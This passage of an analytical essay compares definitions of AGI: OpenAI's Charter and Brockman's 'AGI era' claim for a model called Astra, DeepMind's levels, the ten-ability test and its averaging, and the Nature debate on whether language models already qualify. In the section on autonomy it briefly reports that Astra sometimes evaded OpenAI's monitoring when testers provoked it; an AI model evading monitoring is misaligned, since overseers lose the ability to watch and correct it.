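The Charter's definition of AGI doesn't exclude physical work such as cleaning and car repair, since people pay for it. Some critics nonetheless accuse AI companies of quietly dropping physical work from AGI. A machine without a body could still meet the Charter's definition, because it only has to outperform humans at "most" work. If physical jobs made up 40% of the economy, a system that beat people at 85% of the remaining work would outperform them at 51% of all work.

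The standard would be lower if a company counted only the work people do at computers. In the same economy, a system could then meet it by outperforming people at just over 30% of all work. OpenAI doesn't appear to have made this change in writing. At the launch, though, Brockman emphasised how fast Astra works through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, and offered no evidence about any other kind of work.

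OpenAI is more vulnerable to criticism for changing its definition from "most economically valuable work" to an "era", because it had a written standard before Astra and the same people are involved. In 2019, Brockman described AGI as mastering more fields than any one human. He could have argued that Astra was close to that description, given its 98% score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Instead he called AGI a spiritual concept, so nobody can check whether he is right.

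Brockman may have had an honest reason for being vague. If machines improve gradually, any exact date for AGI is somewhat arbitrary, and even Siegler, who mocks the announcement, doubts that there will be one moment when everything changes. But the difficulty of dating AGI is a poor reason to announce that you have probably reached it. He could have said which jobs Astra does better than people and which it doesn't.

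The timing also weakens Brockman's claim. From October 2025 until April 2026, a panel of experts would have had to verify a formal declaration of AGI, and a large amount of revenue was at stake. The companies then removed those consequences, and just over four months later Brockman could talk about an AGI era without affecting revenue or having anyone verify the claim. But OpenAI had a strong financial motive to declare AGI before 2025 and never did. Perhaps it feared a legal fight with Microsoft, but it may also have thought that its models weren't good enough.

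OpenAI has not officially replaced its definition, so it has not formally lowered its standard. Brockman publicly took credit for AGI without claiming that Astra met the Charter's definition, and when a reporter pressed him, he said the word had no contractual force. Marcus had described this tactic around the start of 2025, when he complained that some people shift their goalposts while others "try to duck specifying goalposts altogether".

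The definition still matters for a promise in OpenAI's Charter. If another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Nobody can estimate that chance if AGI is a spiritual concept. And if OpenAI decides it has already built AGI, no rival can get there first, so the promise will never apply.

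## Two scoring schemes: DeepMind's levels and the ten-ability test

OpenAI had never attached a test to its definition of AGI, so Greg Brockman could announce an "AGI era" without pointing to one. Two groups of researchers have tried to write a standard detailed enough for others to apply. Google DeepMind published a scale of levels in 2023, and in 2025 a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published a test that scores each system out of 100. Both groups define AGI by ability and leave out most of what people mean by agency.

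### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper whose subtitle begins "Levels of AGI", examined nine existing definitions, among them the Turing test and OpenAI's Charter. One of the eight authors is Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Ben Goertzel. They concluded that a definition should follow six principles:

1. It should concern what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. This leaves out consciousness and humanlike understanding.
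2. It should require skill as well as breadth.
3. It should cover mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.
4. A system should count if it could do the work, even if nobody puts it to use.
5. Tests should resemble real tasks that people value, including tasks that nobody pays for.
6. It should describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

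"Levels of AGI" doesn't require physical tasks, noting that most definitions cover only mental ones and that machines' physical abilities seem to lag behind. The lag is a poor reason to leave physical work out, since the same reasoning would excuse machines from anything they do badly. But the paper didn't invent an easier standard, because Legg and Goertzel had long described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do.

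The levels form a grid of performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does at that level). The examples below come from the paper's 2024 revision.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Human workers hired online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
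| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A general system earns a level by reaching it on most tasks, and its percentile on each task is relative to adults who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at writing English, for example, a system must write at least as well as half of the adults who are literate and fluent in English. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but reached only the Emerging level on most other tasks, such as mathematics.

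The name "Emerging AGI" can be confusing because it makes ChatGPT a kind of AGI already. Morris and colleagues thought the Competent level fitted most earlier ideas of AGI better. They placed OpenAI's definition higher, at Virtuoso, which seems too strict. A system that did most paid jobs better than the typical worker would arguably "outperform humans" at them, and the Charter doesn't require it to outperform 99% of people.

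The scale also has no set tasks. Morris and colleagues hesitated to say what share of tasks a system must pass, beyond saying it would be very high and probably below 100%. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers could add new tasks. A sceptic could therefore move the goalposts by answering every success with another task. They reply that the remaining failures will at some point be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice, but somebody still has to decide when that happens.

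### Why autonomy has its own scale

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately, by how people and an AI divide the work. At level 0 people do everything themselves. At level 1 the AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker, and at level 2 it is a consultant that might, for example, summarise documents. At level 3 it is an equal collaborator, and at level 4 it is an expert that leads the work with human guidance. At level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent.

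DeepMind rates autonomy separately from ability because a system's ability only limits how much autonomy people can sensibly give it. Designers and users may choose to give it less. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, learners will still need ordinary cars for their driving tests. Similarly, a company might build an AGI but "choose not to deploy it autonomously". If the definition required autonomy, that system would stop being an AGI as soon as its owner insisted on approving each step, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

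This is a good argument for ignoring how much freedom a system has been given, but it doesn't justify ignoring whether the system can work alone. Two accountants might both work under close supervision, one because her manager insists on approving every entry, the other because he makes serious mistakes without it. Only the second lacks the ability to work alone. Morris and colleagues partly allow for this, since they require an AGI to know when it needs help, and testers could include long jobs in the "wide range" of tasks. They don't require an AGI to set its own goals, and even at level 5 their example is a personal assistant.

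DeepMind's researchers predicted that agents at autonomy level 5 would probably become practical only with a Virtuoso AGI or better. Companies haven't waited for AI that meets that standard. Astra can build a website or install software largely by itself, though nobody has shown that it beats 99% of skilled adults at most tasks, as a Virtuoso AGI would. But level 5 also assumes that an agent acts as people intend without constant oversight, and Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitoring when testers provoked it. The prediction may still be right about agents that people can safely leave alone.

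### DeepMind's later list of ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers could build the tests that DeepMind's levels lacked. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generating outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and managing one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition.

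Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and to a large sample of adults, with the same instructions and tools, and have an independent party check the results. They would then calculate, for each faculty, the percentage of those adults the system outperforms. This produces a profile of ten percentages instead of one total. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three invented profiles and give no results for real systems.

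The list of abilities now includes some agency. Executive functions cover planning, suppressing habitual responses, and setting and maintaining goals. Burnell and colleagues don't specify whether the goals must be the system's own. A system told to organise a conference could show this ability by setting itself a deadline for booking the hall, so the test doesn't seem to require a system to choose its overall goals. Burnell and colleagues treat a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, as separate from its abilities.

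Legg, Meredith Ringel Morris and Allan Dafoe worked on both papers, so some of the same people have changed their standard. The new standard is easier to meet in one way, because it compares a system with a sample representing all adults who finished secondary school, whereas the levels used skilled adults. It is much easier to outperform half of those adults at reasoning about a contract than to outperform half of all lawyers. But the new standard is stricter about breadth. A Competent AGI could be weak at a minority of tasks, while under the new scheme a system that lags behind people in even one faculty doesn't match the generality of human intelligence.

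This doesn't look like moving the goalposts. The levels had no agreed tests, so no machine had been shown to meet them, and the new paper sets no pass mark for AGI. Adding an eleventh faculty after a system had done well on all ten would be harder to defend.

### The ten-ability test

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) opens by complaining that the term acts as a "constantly moving goalpost". It defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Gary Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors, even though its test leaves out the physical skill that his own kitchen test requires.

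They took the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow. Psychologists developed it by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the result into ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
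| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with limited flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name somebody it met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
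| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly multiply 9 × 10 × 11 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 therefore scores 27% and GPT-5 57%, or 58% in another version of the results. Neither gets any points for long-term memory storage. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, explain that developers freeze a model after training, so it can't properly learn anything new once people are using it. It can keep a very long conversation in working memory, but starts afresh in the next one. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, thinks ordinary engineering can fix most of the other gaps, but memory storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024.

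In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the test still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is the score for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, so it does not measure Astra.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples, and let evaluators use the best tests available at the time. Because there is no fixed set of questions, it is hard for a company to train a model on the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders can also reach different totals.

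The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. The sample questions cover calculating an integral, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of *contrapposto* in ancient sculpture, and the paper acknowledges that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the test, not just someone with a degree. Burnell and colleagues object that existing efforts, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without such comparisons, we don't know what a typical well-educated adult would score, which is a serious gap in a test that uses such a person as its standard.

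### How the test treats agency

Planning is the only item that directly tests goal-directed action. It is worth one point out of 100, which GPT-5 already earns. The test-taker only has to devise the plan, so a system could score 100% without carrying one out.

Hendrycks and colleagues define two kinds of autonomous AI separately from AGI. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and "Recursive AI" can, without human input, do all the research needed to create better AI. They say such systems could arrive before or after AGI, so their standard for AGI requires neither kind of autonomy.

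The ten-ability test captures part of agency indirectly, by testing long-term memory. A worker who has forgotten Monday's decisions by Thursday can't run a week-long project without help. Hendrycks and colleagues note that long conversations are a poor substitute for memory on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. A score of zero for memory storage is good evidence that a system would struggle with such a project, though a full score wouldn't prove that it could manage one.

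The ten-ability test's demand for lasting learning isn't new, although giving it exactly 10 points is. A defender of GPT-5 might suspect that the test gives memory its own category because language models lack it, and its designers had certainly seen the models' weaknesses when they chose the weights. But the psychological theory behind the test is much older than ChatGPT, and Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition already required a system to learn to solve problems it hadn't known about when it was created.

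### How averaging changes the score

Adding up the ten scores gives the same result as taking their arithmetic mean, so a high score in one ability can make up for a low score in another. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, limits this compensation, and a single zero makes it zero.

| Scores on the ten abilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
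| 50% on all ten | 50% | 50% |
| 100% on five, 0% on five | 50% | 0% |
| 100% on nine, 0% on one | 90% | 0% |
| 10% on all ten | 10% | 10% |

If the pass mark were 50%, a system that was perfect at half of the abilities and useless at the rest would pass under the arithmetic mean but score zero under the geometric mean. Neither method is obviously right. The arithmetic mean gives 90% to a system that has no long-term memory but is perfect at the other nine abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say could be misleading. The geometric mean gives that system zero, ranking it below one that is weak at everything.

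Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires balance, because a weak ability holds back the others. Fourati uses a formula that covers many kinds of average:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ are the ten scores, and $p$ controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When $p$ is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and with negative values of $p$, weaknesses lower the score even more. GPT-5 gets 58% when $p$ is 1, 50% when it is 0.5, 16% at 0, and about zero at −0.5 and −1. Fourati's final score is the average over $p$ from −1 to 1, which is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

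GPT-5's zero for memory storage would normally make its geometric mean zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing every zero with one millionth of the full mark. The result depends heavily on the replacement value, and one thousandth would have given about 31%. That value is 1,000 times larger, which multiplies the geometric mean of ten scores by the tenth root of 1,000, or almost 2.

Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, to 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. GPT-5's own geometric mean would rise almost as much, with no improvement in the model, if the ten-ability test treated storing and retrieving memories as one ability, as DeepMind's list does. GPT-5's scores of 0% and 40% would be replaced by their average, 20%, and the geometric mean of the resulting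 nine abilities would be about 55%. The result therefore depends as much on how the test groups abilities as on which kind of average it uses.

The same thing happens within each ability. GPT-5 scores 70% on on-the-spot reasoning, but Fourati calculates 19% using a weighted geometric mean, because the model scored zero on working out an unstated rule from feedback.

Fourati supports the lower totals by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (10% to 18%, depending on the version), and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a set of reasoning problems called BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence because test-makers can raise or lower a percentage by choosing easier or harder questions, so there is no reason to expect scores on different tests to match. Fourati also uses a different test for each model.

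The choice of averaging method matters much less near the top of the scale. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Since each ability is worth 10 points, such a model must score more than half marks in every one, and its geometric mean would be at least 93%. Hendrycks and colleagues set AGI at 100%, which requires full marks in every ability whichever average one uses. The averaging method therefore changes how far away AGI looks, but would affect whether a model qualifies only if somebody set a lower pass mark.

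### One claim, six verdicts

The choice of definition matters even before anyone calculates an average. When Aguilera Briones applied a framework called DAF-AGI to the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks, the claim failed under both DeepMind's levels and the ten-ability test but passed under a looser definition:

| What the definition measures | Example | Verdict |
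|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Popular claims that AI beats most people | AGI |
| Position on a scale of abilities | DeepMind's levels | Not AGI |
| Profile on psychological tests | The ten-ability test | Not AGI |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | The ARC-AGI tests | Not AGI |
| Paid work | OpenAI's Charter | Undecided |
| No agreed measure | Critics who reject the term | No yes-or-no answer |

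Like the ten-ability standard, the claim compares a system with a well-educated adult, but it is weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match that adult across the whole range of abilities, whereas "many" tasks could leave out memory altogether. Someone who picks the tasks after seeing the results can nearly always find many that a language model does well.

Aguilera Briones was the only scorer, and a second scorer might well disagree about the Charter. The verdict is "undecided" for lack of evidence that AI has replaced workers, but the Charter only requires systems to outperform people, which testers could check even if AI had replaced no one.

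The framework also rates how clearly each definition states whether AGI must set its own goals. A definition can require this, exclude it or make it a matter of degree, and loses marks only for being unclear. The performance definitions rate "low" because they don't address autonomy. The Charter rates "partial", on the grounds that it implies a position on autonomy without stating it. That is odd, since its definition opens with "highly autonomous", although the Charter doesn't specify who sets the goals.

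Another of the criteria helps distinguish a revised test from a moved goalpost. Aguilera Briones asks whether the threshold was fixed in advance, whether changes are recorded, whether old results can still be interpreted, and whether a change applies only to later results. DeepMind could add tasks to its living benchmark and satisfy all these conditions by publishing each new version before testing anything on it. These conditions are harder to meet with the ten-ability test, because evaluators may use whichever tests are best at the time of grading. If a new model scores 80%, we will need to know whether evaluators used the same tests as in 2025 before we can say how much of the rise from 57% is due to the model.

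## The argument that a system which only answers questions is AGI

DeepMind's levels and the ten-ability test mostly leave out agency, yet language models have fallen short of AGI on both. Some writers have argued since 2023 that language models already qualify, even if they only answer questions. If these writers are right, anyone who objects that a chatbot never acts on its own is adding a requirement to the definition.

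### General-purpose models in 2023

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) argued that language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but we still call it the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could be programmed for many kinds of job. They expected later generations to see ChatGPT the same way, despite its invented citations and arithmetic mistakes.

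Earlier AI systems did only the tasks their engineers had in mind. A 1970s program for diagnosing infections, for example, had no way to receive a request for anything else. Language models can discuss any topic that people have written about online, in dozens of languages, and some also handle images and sound. They can also learn a new task from the request itself. You can make up the word "equiantonyms", explain that it means opposites with the same number of letters, and ask for some, such as "give" and "take".

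In September 2026, Agüera y Arcas told Musser that he thinks a system trained to predict the next word is so versatile because language is "AGI-complete": a system that masters it gains much broader abilities, because people can then ask it for anything. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to train on the entire internet first. Bach is objecting to how models learn, and a trained model could be general even if it learned inefficiently.

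Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish prescriptive critics, who say that a system must pass the test and also work in a particular way, from empirical critics, who predict that a certain kind of system won't pass. They reject prescriptive criticism because passing a good test should be enough, and if it isn't, people should amend the test. On this view, critics can change some standards in good faith. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point out that models can pass law exams without being fully qualified to practise law, so a critic could fairly ask for a better exam.

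A demand for agency can be prescriptive, such as "An AGI must have goals of its own", or it can be a prediction, such as "A system that only answers questions will never manage to run a shop". Somebody could test the prediction by putting such a system in charge of a shop.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig don't claim that AGI needs no agency. They accept that a screwdriver has none, but think a language model is harder to dismiss as a tool, because it has skills its makers didn't foresee and can write prompts for itself. Their example is a test proposed by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million online. The AI might have to find a product that sells, negotiate with a manufacturer by email, and change its marketing as buyers respond.

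Proponents of this argument want to keep consciousness out of the definition, because no theory of consciousness would alter how well a system performs at any task. The same reasoning doesn't work for agency, because a system that can't keep working towards a goal will do badly on Suleyman's test, which measures how much money the system makes.

### "Sparks of AGI" and the meaning of three words

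Also in 2023, Microsoft researchers published a paper known as "Sparks of AGI". They thought one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an "early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system". Much of the AI community accused them of claiming too much.

The following year, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *AGI is what you want it to be* that the claim was quite reasonable if AGI means matching human abilities on a broad range of tasks. But the Microsoft team didn't argue for that meaning. Lambert thought their paper read more like a list of examples and a user manual, and they had used software that the public couldn't access. He attributed the backlash partly to OpenAI's influence on how people understood AGI. OpenAI's definition requires "highly autonomous" systems and was almost five years old when the backlash began, so critics who applied it to GPT-4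 weren't raising the standard.

Lambert thinks AGI "doesn't need to involve the idea of agency", because the term "artificial general intelligence" indicates only a general level of capability. He defines AGI as "an AI system that is generally useful", and he was happy to call GPT-4 an AGI.

Lambert is right that the words "artificial general intelligence" don't require agency, but they don't exclude it either, and the name alone can't settle the definition. The words "driving licence" don't mention eyesight, but you won't get one if you can't read a number plate. People also disagree about whether the word "intelligence" already involves agency. Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Goertzel and Pennachin, who put "artificial general intelligence" on the cover of their book, wanted "autonomous self-control".

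He blames the association on his own field, whose researchers he calls "obsessed with agency and feedback". He recalls a slide in a 2016 tutorial by David Silver that presented strong AI as essentially reinforcement learning combined with deep learning. This may well explain why so many people expect an AGI to act, and it shows that the expectation was common among specialists six years before ChatGPT.

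Lambert points out that a standard can also rise while its wording stays the same. Professional Go players improved after AlphaGo, and he doubts that the original program would beat them now. If people keep improving with the help of AI, the standard "outperforms humans" becomes harder to meet.

The novelist Robin Sloan makes a similar case based on the word "general". In a post that Willison quotes, he argues that landmark systems such as AlphaGo each had a particular purpose, whereas language models opened up a vast range of uses. In *Winter Garden*, Sloan imagines taking a laptop connected to the models of 2026 to the researchers behind an early OpenAI paper on language models, just after they published it. He has no doubt that they would call these models AGI, and asks, "Why don't they say that today?"

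They may have raised their standard without noticing. But their first reaction to the laptop would not be a standard. After a month they might have changed their minds because they found that they had to check everything it did. To show that they moved the goalposts, Sloan would need something they wrote at the time about what would count as AGI.

### The argument in Nature

In February 2026, three years after Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, an article in Nature made the same claim. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* is by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. It is the article that Edward Feser compared to trusting a thermometer. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its starting definition of AGI, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

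They soon loosen it, because no single person can do everything that people can do. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes their revised version, "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. They judge what is "sufficient" by comparison with clear cases, above all human beings. The argument then goes roughly like this:

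1. People have general intelligence, although they make mistakes and nobody knows everything.
2. We judge this by what people say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. To be fair, we should judge machines by the same kind of evidence.
4. Language models provide that evidence, often more of it than we ask of a person.
5. So language models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson, who described their article for the University of California. The lowest covers ordinary literacy and conversation, such as passing a Turing test, which GPT-4.5 has done. The expert tier includes winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any human makes. Chen and colleagues think models have reached the first two tiers.

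Chen and colleagues also answer ten objections. Critics say that language models only recombine text they have seen, like "stochastic parrots", have no model of the world, and understand only words. Chen and colleagues reply that having a world model just means being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, and that language captures a great deal of knowledge about reality. Critics also complain that models make things up and need far more data than a child does. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories too, and that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year.

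The chess reply is weaker than it sounds. The two players are equally good at chess, but if both had to learn bridge, the fast learner would probably be much better at it within months. Learning new things is itself a cognitive task that humans do, so slow learning is relevant to any definition based on those tasks.

The other five objections are that models have no body, agency or sense of self, that they don't deliver what businesses want, and that their intelligence is alien. Chen and colleagues mostly treat these as differences that don't matter, because in their view a system can be intelligent without having a body or making a profit for employers.

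In *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eddy Keming Chen explains the disagreement as "part conceptual, part emotional, and part commercial". The explanation he and his co-authors give includes a version of the goalposts charge. According to Erika Johnson, they accuse industry leaders of demanding perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, none of which we demand of individual people. This is a good criticism of anyone who demands perfection, but it doesn't apply to Gary Marcus, whose definition requires only reliability comparable to a human's.

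### The Oracle of Delphi

Chen and colleagues admit, in a passage that Daily Nous reproduces, that language models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted". Even coding agents usually start work only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy", and give the example of the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. They add that people confuse intelligence with autonomy because humans have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than intelligence.

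The example is partly persuasive. We would call the Oracle intelligent if it could tell any farmer why his olive trees were dying and any general why his last campaign had failed, even if it only spoke when asked.

A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* objects that the Oracle supposedly had a god's purposes behind it and only chose to wait for questions. Chen and colleagues could answer that they were describing an imaginary system, not the Oracle of Greek religion, but the commenter has still found a real difficulty. A god or a priestess has goals, and if we instead picture only a box that produces correct answers, we need to know how it produces them before we call it intelligent.

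Suppose the box works out the answers. To explain why the trees are dying, it has to think of possible causes, compare each with what the farmer has said, and discard the ones that don't fit. This is goal-directed action, the weakest kind of agency, even though the farmer supplied the goal. The Oracle therefore shows that a system can be intelligent without goals of its own, but not that it can be intelligent without pursuing any goal.

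The example is also not very informative about long tasks. Chen and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean forming independent goals and starting work unprompted. An accountant who never starts anything unprompted lacks autonomy in this sense. She is still autonomous in the sense of working without step-by-step direction if she can close a company's books in a month without supervision. Someone who expects an AGI to do her job is therefore not asking for the kind of autonomy that Chen and colleagues say AGI doesn't need.

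Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, says he would have pressed a student for much more argument than this. He suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. If so, he says, language models can never have general intelligence.

A plumber who comes to fix a dripping tap and smells gas will leave the tap, get everyone out of the house and call the gas company. A chatbot that explains how to change a washer, however well, will never do this. Conner is right that people are useful in unfamiliar situations in large part because they respond to surprises in this way, and a system that only answers questions doesn't have to.

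But the plumber's new goal still serves her customer, who cares more about avoiding an explosion than fixing a dripping tap. So the example supports requiring a system to revise its plans when circumstances change, but not requiring it to have projects of its own. It also doesn't show that language models are incapable of general intelligence in principle. In the discussion at Leiter Reports, another commenter points out that models already set themselves subgoals while reasoning, and return to them after reaching a dead end. He adds that companies have good safety reasons not to sell models that develop unpredictable goals, so the lack of such goals may be more a product decision than a limit of the technology.

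### Whether a human standard is biased

Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, accuses Chen and colleagues of inconsistency. They define AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do. When critics say that some of those tasks require a body, Chen and colleagues call this "an anthropocentric bias" and argue that people would consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio. Story agrees that the alien might be intelligent, but says it wouldn't have AGI as they define it, because it couldn't do some of the things humans do.

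He is right about the first definition. Chen and colleagues could reply that controlling one's muscles isn't a cognitive task, or appeal to "sufficient breadth and depth", which the alien may well have. The second reply removes the inconsistency but makes the standard much vaguer. Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so a critic who thinks models lack sufficient breadth has no threshold to check the claim against.

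Their other example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Conner objects that Hawking had a body and was fully capable of acting on his own. Hawking is good evidence that someone can be brilliant without being able to move much, but not that someone can be brilliant without agency, since he had as much of it as anyone.

Chen and colleagues also assume that humans have general intelligence, setting aside the view that nobody does as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". Later the same month, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) asked whether humans are truly general and called AGI a flawed concept in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Their co-author Yann LeCun is one of the best-known AI researchers, so the view is hardly disconnected from the field.

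Comparing machines with people may not give a single answer. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, in unfamiliar combinations. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the Nature article, calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI has it in one sense but not in another.

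### Machines with stored answers

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. His example is a machine like Ned Block's, which looks up every reply in a table. He says only the people who filled in the table would be intelligent.

This is a good objection to a definition that mentions only what a system can do. What it proves about language models is less clear, because they can't contain such a table. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^470 strings of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but even a tiny fraction of them would be far too many to store, since the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

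Maudlin thinks the size of the table doesn't matter, because he only needs to show that an unintelligent system could give the right answers. He then cites language models as proof that such a system needn't be larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Maudlin has a better argument about evidence. In a supermarket, a glance is enough to tell you that something is an apple. If you knew that people had spent years making convincing fake fruit, and that the shop might stock it, you would look more closely. Similarly, it isn't biased to want more evidence from a machine built to produce humanlike text than from a person. When another commenter asked whether performance alone could convince him, Maudlin said no. But he could be convinced by evidence that a machine reaches its answers in a way "appropriately similar" to ours,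 although he doesn't specify how similar.

Maudlin's argument doesn't support requiring agency for AGI. If a machine ran a company by looking up the right action in a table that covered every possible situation, it would be autonomous but no more intelligent than a machine that looks up answers to questions.

Vannacci (2026) raises a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, published in Nature. Vannacci argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for their behaviour. We do have one for language models, since engineers designed them to predict text by statistical optimisation. Establishing AGI would therefore require evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

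No machine could meet that requirement, because everything a machine does results from its mechanism. The argument would also apply to humans. If neuroscientists one day explained all our behaviour in terms of neurons, we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. We can also know that a model predicts text without knowing how it solves a geometry problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature article, told Erika Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems.

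Salvaggio's third objection is that it is circular to evaluate a system with the same tests people used to build it. Engineers trained language models to sound like people, so sounding like a person proves little. The objection is serious for the Turing test but much weaker for a test that uses new mathematical problems, where sounding fluent doesn't make an answer correct. Salvaggio also accepts that a machine whose code runs is functional for coding.

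### Who redefined AGI

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the most direct reply, accusing Chen and colleagues of changing the definition themselves. Their paper, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, expands on a short response they published in Nature. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and that some people have weakened it to mean good scores on standard tests. The last of the three original standards they list is "autonomous goal-directed behavior", and they complain that today's models "lack persistent goals".

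The historical claim is partly right. Goertzel and Pennachin asked for autonomy in 2007, and Legg and Hutter's formula covers environments that need very long plans. But Legg and Hutter didn't require a system to have persistent goals of its own. Marcus's definition doesn't mention autonomy either, although his kitchen test clearly involves it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues first summarise the original meaning of AGI as generality, flexibility, adaptability and transfer to new situations, and add autonomy only near the end, when they explain where current models fall short.

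They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a study they cite, people and language models often reached the same verdict on the reliability of news sources. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers. The researchers found this worrying difference by looking at behaviour, so it is a better reason to improve behavioural tests than to abandon them.

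Chen and colleagues don't seem to have published an answer to either reply in Nature. They could fairly say that they never relied on a single test. But they would still have to answer the complaint that models struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work, because the Oracle example doesn't address it.

### What a loop adds

Lambert raised this problem in 2024 with a puzzle about loops. Suppose that a powerful language model isn't AGI because it only answers questions. A programmer now puts it in a simple loop:

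1. The program shows the model its task and a record of everything done so far.
2. The model replies with the next action, such as running a test.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
4. The program returns to step 1, unless the model has reported that the task is finished.

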